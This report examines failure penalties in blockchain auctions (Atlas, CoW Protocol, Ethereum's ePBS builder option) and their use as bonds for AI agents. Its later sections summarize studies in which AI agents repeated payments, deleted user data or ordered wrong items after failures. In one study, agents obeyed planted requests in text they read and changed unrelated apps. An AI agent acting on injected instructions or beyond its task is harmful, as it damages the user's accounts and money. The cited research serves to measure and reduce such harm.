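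An earlier version on the Polygon blockchain worked similarly. FastLane Labs' *Estimating Solver Gas Charges* puts the maximum charge for a failed solver at twice the combined cost of its own gas and an additional 50,000 units. A solver that reserved 500,000 units would therefore pay for at most 1.1 million, whether it had bid $10 or $10,000. Such a charge discourages careless bids but does little to stop a solver from abandoning a large bid that has become unprofitable.

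Atlas uses other methods to keep out bad bids. The auction system simulates each solver's program, and programs that fail the simulation never reach the blockchain. Atlas also records how often each solver has won and failed, which application developers can use to filter bids, as FastLane Labs' *Reputation* explains. Watts and colleagues designed the failure cost for settings where simulations and reputation are both unreliable. An auction has less need for the failure cost where simulation works well, although a solver could still pass the simulation and then flip its off switch.

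Two details of the live contract could be useful in bonds for AI agents. First, a solver that wants its deposit back has to announce the withdrawal and wait. The contract can still deduct charges from that money during the wait, so a solver can't escape a charge by withdrawing at the last moment. Second, the contract charges the solver nothing for failures caused by the bundler, the party that submits the combined transaction. It can separate these from the solver's own failures because the possible causes are specific errors that code can detect, such as a missing deposit or an altered order. But if a booking failed, an AI agent and an airline's website could each blame the other, and a program might not be able to tell who was right.

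Since the live auctions charge only for gas, Atlas provides no operating record of how solvers behave when the penalty depends on their bids.

### Applying the formula to AI agents

The formula needs a backup that can take over after a failure. In Atlas, rival solvers have already prepared the same trade, so if one fails, the next runs within the same transaction. For task B, the flight booking, a second agent would have to find a suitable ticket and be ready to buy it. Its operator would want payment for that work even when the first agent succeeds.

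The backup also has to be a real competitor. Atlas limits each solver to one bid per block, but a solver can open another account. Suppose it bids $100 from one account and $90 from the other, with 10% of the gas for each, and the order's value then drops to $92. With only the $100 bid and no other successful solver, it would lose $8 by delivering or $10 by failing. With both bids, it can let the first fail for a $1 penalty and fill the order for $90, leaving a $1 profit before gas. The user gets $91 instead of $100. An operator could do the same by entering two agents for one task under different names.

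The promise also has to be an amount of money, as it is in task A. In task B, two agents might offer suitable flights for $540 and $570, so if the first failed and the second delivered, the user would pay $30 more. But if both failed, the formula would base the first agent's penalty on its whole $540 offer, which has no clear connection to the $250 that a late replacement costs the user. In task C, the supplier contract, the agent promises the best available terms, and nobody can subtract one such promise from another.

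Finally, the bidders have to share something scarce. A solver's share of the gas measures how much room it took from its rivals. Agents booking a flight use up time before the deadline instead. If the first agent held the task for three of the four days available, its share could be 75%, and its penalty when the $570 offer succeeded would be $22.50. That would give agents a reason to admit failure early. But the user's extra cost depends on how fares move during those days, and they may not rise steadily.

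Most users would hire a single agent. That agent would have a 100% share and no rival to reduce its penalty, so it would owe the entire promised payment. In task A, it would owe $30,000 for a failure that cost the principal $300, and the principal would still have the 10 ETH. The operator would owe far less for the same failure if the parties worded the promise as an improvement on a minimum price. If the principal demanded at least $29,900 and the agent promised $100 more, the penalty would be only $100, and a solver facing a $300 loss would default.

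## What do data from existing systems show about failure penalties?

CoW Protocol, an order-flow auction, charges solvers that promise a trade and don't carry it out, so it provides the kind of evidence that Atlas lacks. Researchers have also studied a similar problem among the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks, but so far only by replaying past blocks.

In a CoW auction, each solver proposes a way to fill users' orders. CoW scores the proposal mainly by its surplus, the amount by which users would do better than the worst price they said they would accept. The winner then has a short window in which to execute. CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards* sets out what a winner owes if it misses the deadline. For an auction with a single order, the rule comes down to this:

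- penalty = the smaller of the runner-up's score and the penalty cap
- penalty cap = the smaller of $20 and a set fraction of the order's volume

On Ethereum, the fraction is 1 basis point (0.01%) for most pairs of tokens and a tenth of that for pairs whose prices move together. On other blockchains, it ranges from 1 to 3 basis points for ordinary pairs. This automatic penalty is separate from the solver's bond, which CoW Protocol's token holders can vote to slash for certain pricing violations under the protocol's *EBBO rules*.

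Suppose the winner promises a surplus of $10, the runner-up offers $8, and the winner fails. Expectation damages would be $10, the promised amount. CoW charges $8 before applying its cap, because the user would have received $8 if the winner had stayed out of the auction. In the failure-cost auction, the winner would owe at most the $2 difference, because the runner-up fills the order immediately, whereas in CoW the order has to wait for a later auction.

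The cap usually matters more than the score. A $30,000 order, the size of task A, has a cap of $3. For a $300,000 order, 1 basis point would be $30, so the $20 limit applies. The cap stops growing above $200,000, so the largest orders have the weakest protection relative to their size.

These sums are small compared with what a solver can lose by delivering. If ETH falls by 1% in task A, a solver buying the 10 ETH for its own account loses $300, a hundred times the cap. If ETH's volatility is 60% a year, a typical move over 12 seconds is about 0.04%, which would lose the solver four times the cap if the price fell. Some solvers are less exposed because they fill orders from trading pools on the blockchain, where prices change only when somebody trades. CoW Protocol says it chose the caps so that solvers would very probably execute, given the price movements it expects during the window. Its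 core team can set the fraction anywhere from zero to 10 basis points.

If only one solver bids, the runner-up's score is zero, and so is the penalty. In marco_at_quasi's forum thread *Thoughts about second price auction in case of reverts*, another participant pointed out that a lone bidder could promise a trillion dollars, fail and owe nothing. A bond that copied CoW's rule would therefore not protect a principal who hires a single agent.

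### Where the money goes

A user whose order fails receives none of the penalty. CoW puts the money into a pool and divides it among solvers every week as extra pay for bidding well and executing reliably. *CIP-85* (2026), the proposal that created the pool, at first left penalties with the DAO, the token holders' organization that governs the protocol. One participant in the discussion objected that the DAO would then profit from failures while the solvers bore all the risk. The proposer eventually agreed and redirected the penalties to the pool.

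Adding penalties to the pool that pays solvers weakens the deterrent, because a solver with a 20% share of the pool gets back 20% of its own penalty. A $3 penalty therefore costs it $2.40. The proposer accepted this partly because some failures are unavoidable, and solvers as a group now recover the penalties they pay for those. On Base and Gnosis Chain, keeping penalties out of the pool would have cut total payments to solvers from 50% of the protocol's revenue to less than 10% at times.

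Another concern in the discussion was that a careless solver could bid on everything, fail often, and earn back its penalties from the pool. Since June 30, 2026, CoW has multiplied each solver's claim on the pool by its success rate, the share of its wins that it executes on time. This change may now deter failure more than the penalty does. Suppose a solver wins 700 orders a week, executes 630 of them, and receives $12,000 from the pool, a tenth of the total. One more failure would lower its success rate to 629/700 and reduce its weekly payment by about $17, while the penalty on a $30,000 order is $3. A lone bidder owes no penalty but would still lose the $17.

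The $12,000 figure is plausible for a large solver. The calculations in *CIP-85* imply that the pool on Ethereum would have received about 39 ETH a week between December 2025 and February 2026, or $117,000 at $3,000 per ETH. But the loss from each failure depends on how many orders the solver wins, and one that won only 70 a week and received the same payment would lose ten times as much per failure.

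UniswapX penalizes failure only by temporarily excluding firms that exceed the cancellation limit described earlier. A firm loses nothing by cancelling below the limit, but crossing it can cost the firm everything it would have earned while excluded. If the limit ignores the size of cancellations, a firm does best to save them for its largest losses. A firm that earns $500 a day gives up $500 for each day it is excluded, whether it cancelled to avoid a $50 loss or a $5,000 one. As with CoW's pool, the user whose trade failed gets nothing.

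### How penalties change bids

*How penalties affect bidding of solvers*, a February 2026 post on CoW's forum, works out what a solver should bid when it might fail. Suppose it has found a trade with a surplus of $10 and a 90% chance of going through. If it bids b and the runner-up bids r, there are two outcomes:

- If the trade succeeds, the solver keeps 10 − b for itself and receives b − r from CoW, which adds up to 10 − r.
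- If the trade fails, the solver pays r.

The expected profit is 0.9 × (10 − r) − 0.1 × r, which simplifies to 9 − r. The solver's own bid does not appear in this formula, so it affects only whether the solver wins. Winning is profitable only when the runner-up bids less than $9, so the solver does best to bid exactly $9, whatever its rivals bid. More generally, it should bid the surplus multiplied by the probability of success.

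If a trade with a $10 surplus succeeds, the user gets $9 and the solver keeps $1 to cover its penalties on failed trades. If the $10 is 0.5% of the order, keeping that $1 makes the user's price 0.05% worse. Users therefore pay for the penalties through worse prices rather than a visible fee.

The calculation leaves out both caps. CoW also limits the rewards it pays to winners, which leads solvers to keep a larger cut and makes the best bid depend on the competition. A penalty cap c has the opposite effect, because it reduces the risk that the solver has to cover. Once c is less than the surplus S times the probability of success p, the best bid becomes:

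bid = S − c × (1 − p) / p

Under the post's example cap of $20, a solver with a $100 surplus and a 90% chance of success should bid about $97.78 instead of $90.

CoW has since replaced the fixed cap with the per-order caps described above, which also changes the first example. A $10 surplus equal to 0.5% of the order means the order is worth $2,000, so its cap is now 20 cents. The same formula then gives a bid of $9.98. The user's hidden cost has fallen from $1 to about 2 cents, but the solver now risks at most 20 cents in direct penalties.

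A lower cap therefore gives users better prices as long as failures are accidental. If solvers can choose to fail, a lower cap also brings back the free option. The February post shows this with a second model, in which a trade has a small chance of becoming much more valuable before the solver executes it. The following illustrative numbers are based on that model.

Suppose a $30,000 order offers a certain surplus of $10, plus a one-in-ten chance that the price will move and add $300. The average surplus is $40, so a solver that intends to deliver every time can bid up to $40. Another solver could plan to deliver only if the price moves. If the penalty for failure is capped at $3, this solver can bid as much as $283 and break even, because it gains $27 one time in ten and loses $3 the other nine times. It would outbid every solver that intends to deliver, and the user would receive nothing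 nine times out of ten. To remove this advantage, the cap must be at least $30, the average value of the price move.

The post acknowledges that this model is artificial but argues that ordinary price movements create a similar incentive. It adds that solvers seemed to overbid regularly at the time and to cover their penalties with rewards from successful trades.

### How often solvers fail

The most direct figures come from solvers' own queries of public data. Using two weeks of auctions, marco_at_quasi calculated that solvers failed in 10% of them. The failure rate was 80% when another solver had also failed in the same auction.

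The second number presumably comes from auctions with several winners, each filling different orders, because losing solvers never try to execute. If so, it shows that failures cluster in time but doesn't measure how often the runner-up for the same order would have failed. marco_at_quasi offers it only as a proxy for that rate.

Even as a proxy, it is evidence against the assumption in Watts and colleagues' model that solvers fail independently. If they did, the failure rate would be 10% whether or not another solver had failed. It also suggests that the runner-up's score overstates what users lose when the winner fails. If the runner-up promised $8 but would have failed four times out of five in the same conditions, the winner's failure cost the user only $1.60 on average. marco_at_quasi proposed multiplying the runner-up's score by an estimate of the current chance of success, but CoW's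 present formula doesn't do this.

A solver called Wraxyn published its own record in a reply to the February post. Over about 49 days it won 5,000 times and failed 568 times, or 11%. In 63 of those cases the trade was still valid, but the shared software that submits trades for many solvers sent it after the deadline, 52 times by a single block. Wraxyn still had to pay. Larger teams may run their own submission software, which can retry a failing trade or switch to another route. The shared software drops a trade the first time a simulation fails. Two solvers with equally good routes can therefore have different failure rates.

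The two sources roughly agree on the overall rate, and others can check it because the underlying data are public. But both posters were arguing for gentler penalties, and neither sample covers more than a few weeks. Wraxyn's count also doesn't separate the remaining 505 failures into trades that could not be executed and trades the solver chose to abandon. Both samples predate the current caps, so they can't show how solvers behave when a failure on a $30,000 order costs $3. Measuring the penalty's effect would require comparing failure rates before and after a change in the cap.

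An older forum post, *Move Solver Rewards Mechanism from Theory to Practice*, describes one solver that chose to fail. Prices had moved after the solver won, and executing would have cost it more than 0.01 ETH, the largest penalty it could face. The solver took the penalty, which the post defends as reasonable. Most of the next-best solvers would also have failed, but one had allowed for a larger loss and would have completed the trade. This illustrates the delivery rule, since the trade was still possible and the cap determined which solvers were willing to make it.

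The same post describes an auction in which the solver's trade would have worked in any of five consecutive blocks, yet CoW recorded a failure. A member of CoW's team conceded that the system sometimes penalized solvers for its own slowness. The team chose to work on faster auctions rather than a way to assign blame, reasoning that the difference would become negligible once execution took a single block. An operator booking flights doesn't have that remedy because it can't make an airline's website faster.

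### The builder's free option

A failure in CoW mainly hurts one user, but a planned Ethereum upgrade called Glamsterdam will let a single firm cancel a whole block of other people's transactions. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and the network picks a validator to propose each one. More than 90% of the time, the validator buys the block's contents from a specialist firm called a builder. Currently, trusted intermediaries called relays pass on the builders' bids and publish the winning block once the validator has signed. Glamsterdam makes relays unnecessary. Under its new arrangement, enshrined proposer-builder separation (ePBS), the builder will commit to a block at the start of the 12 seconds and reveal the contents itself some seconds later.

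*The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) examines what a builder could do with those seconds. Builders often work closely with trading firms that buy a token on Ethereum to sell it on an outside exchange such as Binance. If the outside price falls before the deadline, the builder can withhold some of the block's data. The network then treats the block as empty, so the losing trades never happen and everyone else's transactions must wait for a later block.

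The builder pays its bid to the validator whether or not it withholds, as in Resnick's case of full upfront payment, so it loses nothing by withholding unless there is a further penalty.

The paper tracks one block in which the builder Titan started with a profit of 0.058 ETH. ETH's price then fell, and the block became unprofitable after about 3.5 seconds. By the eighth second, the loss was 0.064 ETH, which Titan could have avoided under the new system.

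To estimate how often this would happen, Mazorra and colleagues examined about 1.9 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025. They revalued the trades in each block at Binance prices up to eight seconds later and counted the blocks that had become unprofitable. Withholding would have paid in 0.82% of the blocks examined. On March 4, 2025, a volatile day, the figure was 6.1%.

Builders also varied around this average. Withholding would have been profitable in 0.66% of blocks for Titan, which earns most of its income from other kinds of transactions, and in 23% for gigabuilder, a tiny builder that earned about 85% of its block value from trades against outside exchanges.

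No builder in the sample actually had the option, so these figures estimate the incentive to use it. They could be too low because builders with the option would have made larger and riskier trades. They could also be too high because the trading firm's own selling on Binance caused some of the price falls. The paper attributes several of the most extreme cases on February 3, 2025 to trades of over $1 million each that moved the outside price.

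### Fixed penalties

The researchers used the same data to test penalties. They applied the delivery rule and counted the blocks in which revealing would still have cost the builder more than the penalty. A penalty of 0.075 ETH reduced the number of such blocks by about 75%, 0.15 ETH by 83%, and 0.5 ETH by 87%. Raising the penalty from 0.075 to 0.5 ETH thus removed only about another 12% of the original cases.

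The blocks that remain are the ones with the largest losses. This is clearest on the four most volatile days in the sample. The table shows the share of blocks builders would have withheld on those days under no penalty, a fixed penalty of 0.5 ETH, and an adaptive penalty explained below. It also shows the option's total value to builders.

| Day | Withheld, no penalty | Withheld, fixed 0.5 ETH | Withheld, adaptive | Option value, no penalty | Option value, fixed 0.5 ETH |
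|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2024 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 41.3 ETH | 20.2 ETH |
| August 5, 2024 | 3.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 48.2 ETH | 22.3 ETH |
| February 3, 2025 | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 46.8 ETH | 23.3 ETH |
| March 4, 2025 | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 40.0 ETH | 8.8 ETH |

On August 5, the fixed penalty would have prevented more than 90% of the failures but removed only about half of the option's value. Seven blocks accounted for more than half of that day's value, averaging at least 3.4 ETH each, so a 0.5 ETH penalty would barely have affected them.

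A shorter deadline can replace part of a penalty. Cutting the builder's window from eight seconds to two would have reduced withheld blocks by more than 77%, slightly more than the reduction from a 0.075 ETH penalty. But the longer window is one of the upgrade's benefits because it gives the network more time to distribute and check data. Penalties also require builders to have more capital and make it harder for new firms to enter.

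Mazorra and colleagues also considered tying the penalty to the builder's bid, as Watts and colleagues do for solvers. They rejected the idea because bids were a poor guide to when builders would want to fail, with a correlation of only 0.52. A high bid may mean that a block contains many valuable transactions, which makes the builder less likely to withhold it. Builders and validators could also evade such a rule by agreeing on a low official bid and settling the rest privately.

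### A penalty that adapts

The researchers' preferred solution doesn't require anyone to predict prices. The network raises the penalty after each failure and lowers it slightly after each delivery:

next penalty = current penalty + η × (y − α)

Here y is 1 if the builder failed and 0 if it delivered, α is the failure rate the network tolerates, and η sets the step size. The penalty has a minimum and a maximum. *Dynamic Penalties for ePBS* (2025), a follow-up proposal that Mazorra co-wrote, suggests tolerating one failure in 201 blocks, or about 0.5%. Each failure adds 0.02 ETH to the penalty and each delivery subtracts 0.0001 ETH, so it takes 200 deliveries, or 40 minutes, to cancel one failure. If more than one block in 201 fails, the penalty keeps rising until fewer builders find it worthwhile to withhold.

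The proposal tests the rule on the same period, from January 2024 to March 2025. The table shows the results for three tolerated failure rates, each with steps of about 0.02 ETH.

| Tolerated failure rate | Actual failure rate | Mean penalty | Median penalty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.11 ETH | 0.08 ETH | 0.71 ETH |
| 0.49% | 0.30% | 0.03 ETH | 0.01 ETH | 0.47 ETH |
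| 1.00% | 0.42% | 0.01 ETH | 0.00 ETH | 0.42 ETH |

With the suggested settings, builders would have failed in 0.30% of blocks, compared with 0.82% without a penalty. The mean penalty would have been 0.03 ETH, or $90 at $3,000 per ETH. The 0.30% rate is below the tolerated rate because few builders want to fail on quiet days, even when the penalty is close to zero.

The adaptive rule is also cheaper for honest builders than a fixed penalty with the same effect. A fixed penalty must be about 0.5 ETH to reduce the failure rate to 0.1%, while an adaptive penalty averages about 0.1 ETH for the same result. But on three of the four volatile days, the adaptive penalty allowed slightly more failures than the fixed one.

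One reason is that the rule raises the penalty only after builders have failed. If a sudden crash starts when the penalty is at its median of 0.01 ETH, the first builder to withhold a block pays that amount, and the second pays about 0.03 ETH. Ten failures in a row raise the penalty only to about 0.21 ETH. The highest penalty in the test was 0.47 ETH, far below the 3.4 ETH or more that builders could have saved on each of the seven most valuable blocks of August 5.

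*Dynamic Penalties for ePBS* acknowledges that the rule won't prevent failures in the most extreme conditions. It adds that even a failure rate below 0.5% could do considerable harm, because the failures would be concentrated when users most need their transactions to go through. An average failure rate can therefore be misleading about whether a penalty works. However, exploiting the option takes some preparation, so the paper suggests that many builders might not bother if it rarely pays, and would then be unable to use it when a large opportunity arrives.

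The test also assumes that builders would have assembled the same blocks under the new rules, and that every failure is deliberate. But a bug in widely used software might stop many builders from delivering. Fifty missed blocks in a row, or ten minutes' worth, would raise the penalty by 1 ETH even though nobody had tried to exploit anything. The rule would treat the bug the same way as a market crash because it depends only on whether the block arrived. The proposal also doesn't analyze in detail whether an attacker could delay a rival's messages to make it miss the deadline.

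The proposal would remove the penalty from circulation, so it would discipline builders without compensating the users whose transactions had to wait. CoW also pays nothing to the people harmed by a failure.

### What Ethereum adopted

Ethereum's developers haven't included any of these penalties in the upgrade's specification. Under *EIP-7732* (D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues, 2024), a builder that withholds a block owes nothing beyond its bid, and it owes the bid only if enough validators saw the proposing validator's part of the block in time. *EIP-7732* reached last call for comments, with a deadline of November 1, 2026. It lists the free option among the upgrade's risks and mentions variable penalties only as a proposal.

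The adaptive rule's designers presented it to the teams that write Ethereum's software and asked for feedback, according to *EIP-7732 Breakout Room Call #28, December 5, 2025* (2025). Participants also discussed a variant in which validators, rather than builders, would pay the penalty. One developer objected that a software bug could then cost validators their capital.

The specification would need other changes to support large penalties, because it lets a builder join with a deposit of 1 ETH, while the adaptive proposal allows penalties of up to 8 ETH. The proposal would therefore require builders to hold enough money to cover their bids and possible penalties before they can bid, similar to the escrow in the failure-cost auction.

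The upgrade isn't live yet. On November 26, 2026, developers scheduled it for December 15 on the Hoodi test network but hadn't chosen a date for the main network, as EconoTimes reported in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). Once it is live on the main network, researchers will be able to measure how often builders withhold blocks when the only cost is a bid they have to pay either way.

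### Could bonds for AI agents adapt in the same way?

An adaptive bond would suit a platform that handles many similar tasks, because the platform could set it without knowing why agents fail or how much each failure saves them. Suppose a flight-booking platform tolerates failures on 5% of bookings. It could raise the required bond by $19 after each failure and lower it by $1 after each success. The bond would then rise whenever more than 5% of bookings failed.

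The rule works only if results arrive quickly. Ethereum's validators vote within the same 12 seconds on whether a block's data arrived, so the network can adjust the penalty almost immediately. A flight booking might take a day to confirm, which is probably fast enough on a busy platform. In task C, nobody knows for months whether the supplier was a good choice. By then the agent may have signed dozens of other contracts under a bond that was too small.

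The platform would also have to decide whose failures affect an operator's bond. Ethereum's proposal uses one penalty level for all builders, so a builder that fails makes failure more expensive for its competitors too. This is reasonable when a market crash tempts every builder to fail. But a careful booking operator would object if it had to post a larger bond because a rival's agent kept choosing the wrong dates. The platform could instead keep a separate level for each operator, but an operator with a bad record could then return under a new name and post the smallest bond again.

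## What changes when a failed attempt leaves damage behind?

Penalties in order-flow auctions can be simple because a failed trade reverts, so the user loses only time and perhaps a better price. Some blockchains don't charge a fee for failed transactions, a feature called revert protection that Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024) analyze.

When a failed transaction reverts, the user loses only the benefit the trade would have brought, so an auction can base its penalties on bids alone. The next solver also starts from the same point as the first. An AI agent that works through websites, emails and card payments has neither advantage.

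### Four kinds of failure

An agent can deliver nothing, deliver less than it promised, deliver the wrong thing, or cause harm outside the task.

| Failure | Task A: selling 10 ETH | Task B: booking a flight | Task C: supplier contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The trade reverts | No ticket by Friday | No contract |
| Less | The agent sells only 6 ETH | The ticket has no checked bag | The contract covers nine months instead of twelve |
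| Wrong thing | The agent borrows money to buy more ETH | The ticket is for the wrong date | The supplier can't make the goods |
| Harm outside the task | The agent lets a stranger's program spend the principal's other tokens | The agent cancels the principal's hotel | The agent reveals the principal's other suppliers' prices |

A penalty for non-delivery fits the first row best. If the agent in task B books nothing, a $250 bond covers the extra cost of a late replacement. Partial delivery is harder to price. If only a $40 checked bag is missing, the agent should forfeit something, but less than $250, so the agreement needs a separate charge for each missing condition.

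If the agent buys the wrong thing, the operator forfeits the bond, but the bond is too small to cover the loss. Suppose the agent spends $560 on a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date. The principal loses the $560 and pays $250 extra for a late replacement, for a total loss of $810. Harm outside the task may not trigger the bond. If an agent books the right flight but also cancels the principal's hotel, it has delivered what it promised, so the operator gets the bond back.

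A bond for non-delivery can even encourage damage. Suppose that on Friday evening the agent finds an unclear listing on a resale site, with a 30% chance that the ticket is the right one and a 70% chance that it is useless and non-refundable. The operator forfeits $250 if the agent stops, but expects to forfeit only 70% of $250, or $175, if it buys. The principal loses $250 if the agent stops, but expects to lose 70% of $810, or $567, if it buys. The operator therefore does better by gambling with the principal's money. This conflict hardly arises in an auction with reverts, because a failed attempt costs the user little more than no attempt. It also disappears if the operator must repay the wasted fare, because buying then costs the operator an expected $567 as well.

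### How often agents leave damage

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied what agents do after their own code fails halfway, for example after adding an item to a shopping cart but before ordering it. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, payments, email and similar tasks. They could compare the apps' databases before the failure, just after it, and at the end of the run, because the runs can be replayed exactly.

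In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent did something harmful when it continued. Weighting the sample to match the full set of runs gives an estimated rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In the others, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The damage remained at the end of all 30 runs. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping app, and most involve old or small models such as GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b.

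Newer models handle some of these situations much better. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models in AppWorld. In one test, an action returned an error that didn't show whether the action had gone through, so an agent that retried without checking might pay twice. On average, these errors made models fail 21.8% of the tasks they would otherwise have passed. But Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate only fell from 96.6% to 96.2%, and GPT-6 Astra's stayed at about 91%.

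The same two models did much worse when text they read included a request to change something in an app unrelated to the task. Fable 5.1's pass rate fell to 53.2% and GPT-6 Astra's to 65.2%. The researchers planted these requests, so the figures don't measure how often agents act outside the task in ordinary use. But they suggest that harm outside the task, which a non-delivery bond is least likely to cover, may persist after double payments become rare.

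### What happens to the backup

The failure-cost auction relies on backups, which work less well once the first attempt has changed something. Suppose two agents offer suitable flights for $540 and $570. The first buys a non-refundable $540 ticket for the wrong date, and the second then buys the right one for $570. The auction's formula charges the first agent's operator at most $30, the difference between the offers. But the principal has lost $570, having paid $1,110 for a flight that should have cost $540.

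The backup agent also has to know what the first agent did. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The first agent pays, and a second takes over before the receipt goes out. If the second starts from the beginning, it pays the invoice again. If it sees the payment and reports success, nobody sends the receipt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a retry also duplicates a payment when the first one succeeded but its confirmation was lost.

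A good record of the first agent's work helps, but agents don't always act on it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) examined 19 tasks in which the record showed that an update was complete. Successor agents repeated the update twice, both times on the same task. Deng and colleagues propose a stricter method, in which software lists what is finished and what remains before the second agent suggests a plan, then checks the whole plan against that list before allowing any changes. In an audit, the method captured 62 of 68 required changes, so it can still miss part of a task.

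A bonded backup is also hard to price. A solver can set its bid in advance because it knows that any earlier failed attempt will be reverted. An operator asked to take over a half-finished booking would want to inspect it first and charge for any repairs. If the principal ended up with two tickets, each operator could blame the other.

Software can restore part of what reverts provide by delaying the steps that nobody can undo. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can recall the confirmation email. The Atomix system makes the reservations immediately but delays the email until all of them succeed. If the flight fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

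The researchers tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks in which each call to an outside tool had a 30% chance of a fault. It completed 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects. Six alternatives completed between 0% and 7%, though one that replayed work from saved checkpoints reached 53%. Even when Atomix works perfectly, someone still has to pay the hotel's cancellation fee.

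### Recourse: a bond for the remaining harm

Residual loss is the harm that remains after everything recoverable has been undone. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a system called Recourse, in which the operator's bond pays for this loss. Unlike a failure bond, a Recourse bond covers damage from an action the agent was allowed to take. It pays nothing if the agent never acts.

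Recourse divides actions into three classes:

- **Reversible** actions, such as editing a file with saved versions, need no bond because software can reliably undo them.
- **Compensable** actions can cause lasting harm, but within limits that the parties can set beforehand and measure afterwards. An example is deleting too much from a database that has a recent backup.
- **Excluded** actions include leaks of private data, irreversible transfers of money and physical actions. Recourse leaves these to human approval.

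Sorting actions into classes like these is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, drafted labels for 536 tools agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. But when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 rated the tool's actions as harder to undo. Whether an action can be undone often depends on circumstances, such as whether anyone has already read a message the agent wants to delete.

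For a compensable action, the operator registers a contract before the agent acts. The contract specifies the action, the part of the system it may affect, the program that will attempt recovery, the losses covered, the payout formula and its cap, the required evidence, and the deadlines. The software blocks the action if a requirement is not met, such as having a recent backup or enough money in the bond to cover this action and any open claims.

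If the action fails, the recovery program runs before anyone is paid. This keeps the payout small and lets the contract measure the damage that remains. If Recourse slashed the bond first, someone would have to estimate the damage while part of it was still repairable. An operator can't avoid paying by skipping the recovery. If no valid record of the recovery arrives by the deadline, the bond stays frozen until the contract's default rule or an arbitrator settles the claim.

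Recourse then relies on signed receipts for the original action and the recovery, which it sorts into four levels by who can vouch for them. The examples here are illustrative.

| Level | Who vouches for the facts | Example | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Anyone, by checking public records | A token transfer on a blockchain | Automatic |
| L1 | The company that provides the service | A booking record signed by the airline | Automatic |
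| L2 | The operator's own software | The agent's activity log | Arbitration |
| L3 | The person making the claim | The principal's account of what happened | The contract's default rule |

The automatic route uses optimistic settlement, which accepts a claim as true unless someone stakes money to dispute it before a deadline. The routing rule first excludes claims for harm outside the agreed scope or the covered losses. The remaining claims settle automatically if the receipts are good enough, the recovery record is valid, the formula gives a definite amount, and the bond can pay it. If any condition fails, the claim goes to an arbitrator.

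### Deleting too much from a database

Bindschaedler and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may delete rows from one named section of a customer's Postgres database. The payout depends on how many rows are permanently lost and how long the database is down, and is capped at $1,000. The operator posts a $10,000 bond.

Suppose the contract pays $2 per lost row and $10 per minute of downtime. The agent deletes far more rows than it should. A signed receipt records the command and the state of the database before and after. The recovery program restores the latest backup, but 200 rows the customer added after that backup are lost, and the database is down for 30 minutes. A second receipt records both figures. The customer claims $400 for the rows and $300 for the downtime, and the bond pays $700 if nobody disputes the claim in time.

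If the customer had lost 500 rows, the formula would give $1,300, which is above the $1,000 cap. In the paper's loss calculations, such a claim is paid up to the cap, but the paper's routing test excludes losses above the cap, so it is unclear whether the customer would get $1,000 or nothing.

If the agent had deleted rows from a different section, the rule would exclude the claim, even though the agent had strayed further from its instructions. Recourse relies on software to block such actions before they happen. The rule would also exclude harm from data that the agent copied and leaked. Showing that nobody copied any data can be harder than counting missing rows.

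The recovery itself can cause harm. Waghmare and Sufi tested an undo procedure that removed a table an agent had created. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the procedure had also erased a row that someone added to the table later. For recourse, the contract therefore has to cover the recovery program's side effects too.

### What the tests found

Most of the results come from a simulation of Postgres operations with injected faults, which measures harm in units of one deleted row. In the main result, Recourse left 49.8% less uncompensated harm (95% interval ±12.6 percentage points, across ten random starting points) than a system with permission checks and local recovery but no bond.

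The following figures are from one setting of the simulation:

| System | Harm caused | Undone | Paid from the bond or escrow | Uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission checks and local recovery | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Centralized escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

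Recourse left 2,530 fewer units uncompensated than local recovery did. More than half of that reduction, 1,332 units, came from blocking actions, and payouts account for the other 1,198. The payout rules limited payouts to about a third of the 3,668 units that remained after recovery. Blocking risky actions doesn't require a bond, and some of the blocked actions might have been useful.

Centralized escrow reduced harm exactly as much as the blockchain version because it used the same payout rule, so the blockchain added nothing to the measured reduction. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that it provides other benefits: no single company controls the money, outsiders can dispute claims, the bond pays even if the operator refuses to cooperate, and the record survives if the operator closes. These benefits follow from the design, and the simulation doesn't measure their value.

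They do estimate the blockchain fees. Assuming ETH is worth $3,000 and using their assumed gas price for Ethereum, registering the contract and settling one undisputed claim would cost about $167 in gas, or two-thirds of a $250 claim in task B. At the much lower gas price they measured on the Base Sepolia test network, the same operations would cost about 6 cents. Neither figure includes arbitration fees or the cost of locking up money.

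With a bond of half the payout cap, 6,260 units went uncompensated. A bond equal to the cap reduced this to 4,760, and larger bonds did not reduce it further because no claim could exceed the cap. As the bond increased across the sizes tested, the share of it in use fell from 67% to 3%.

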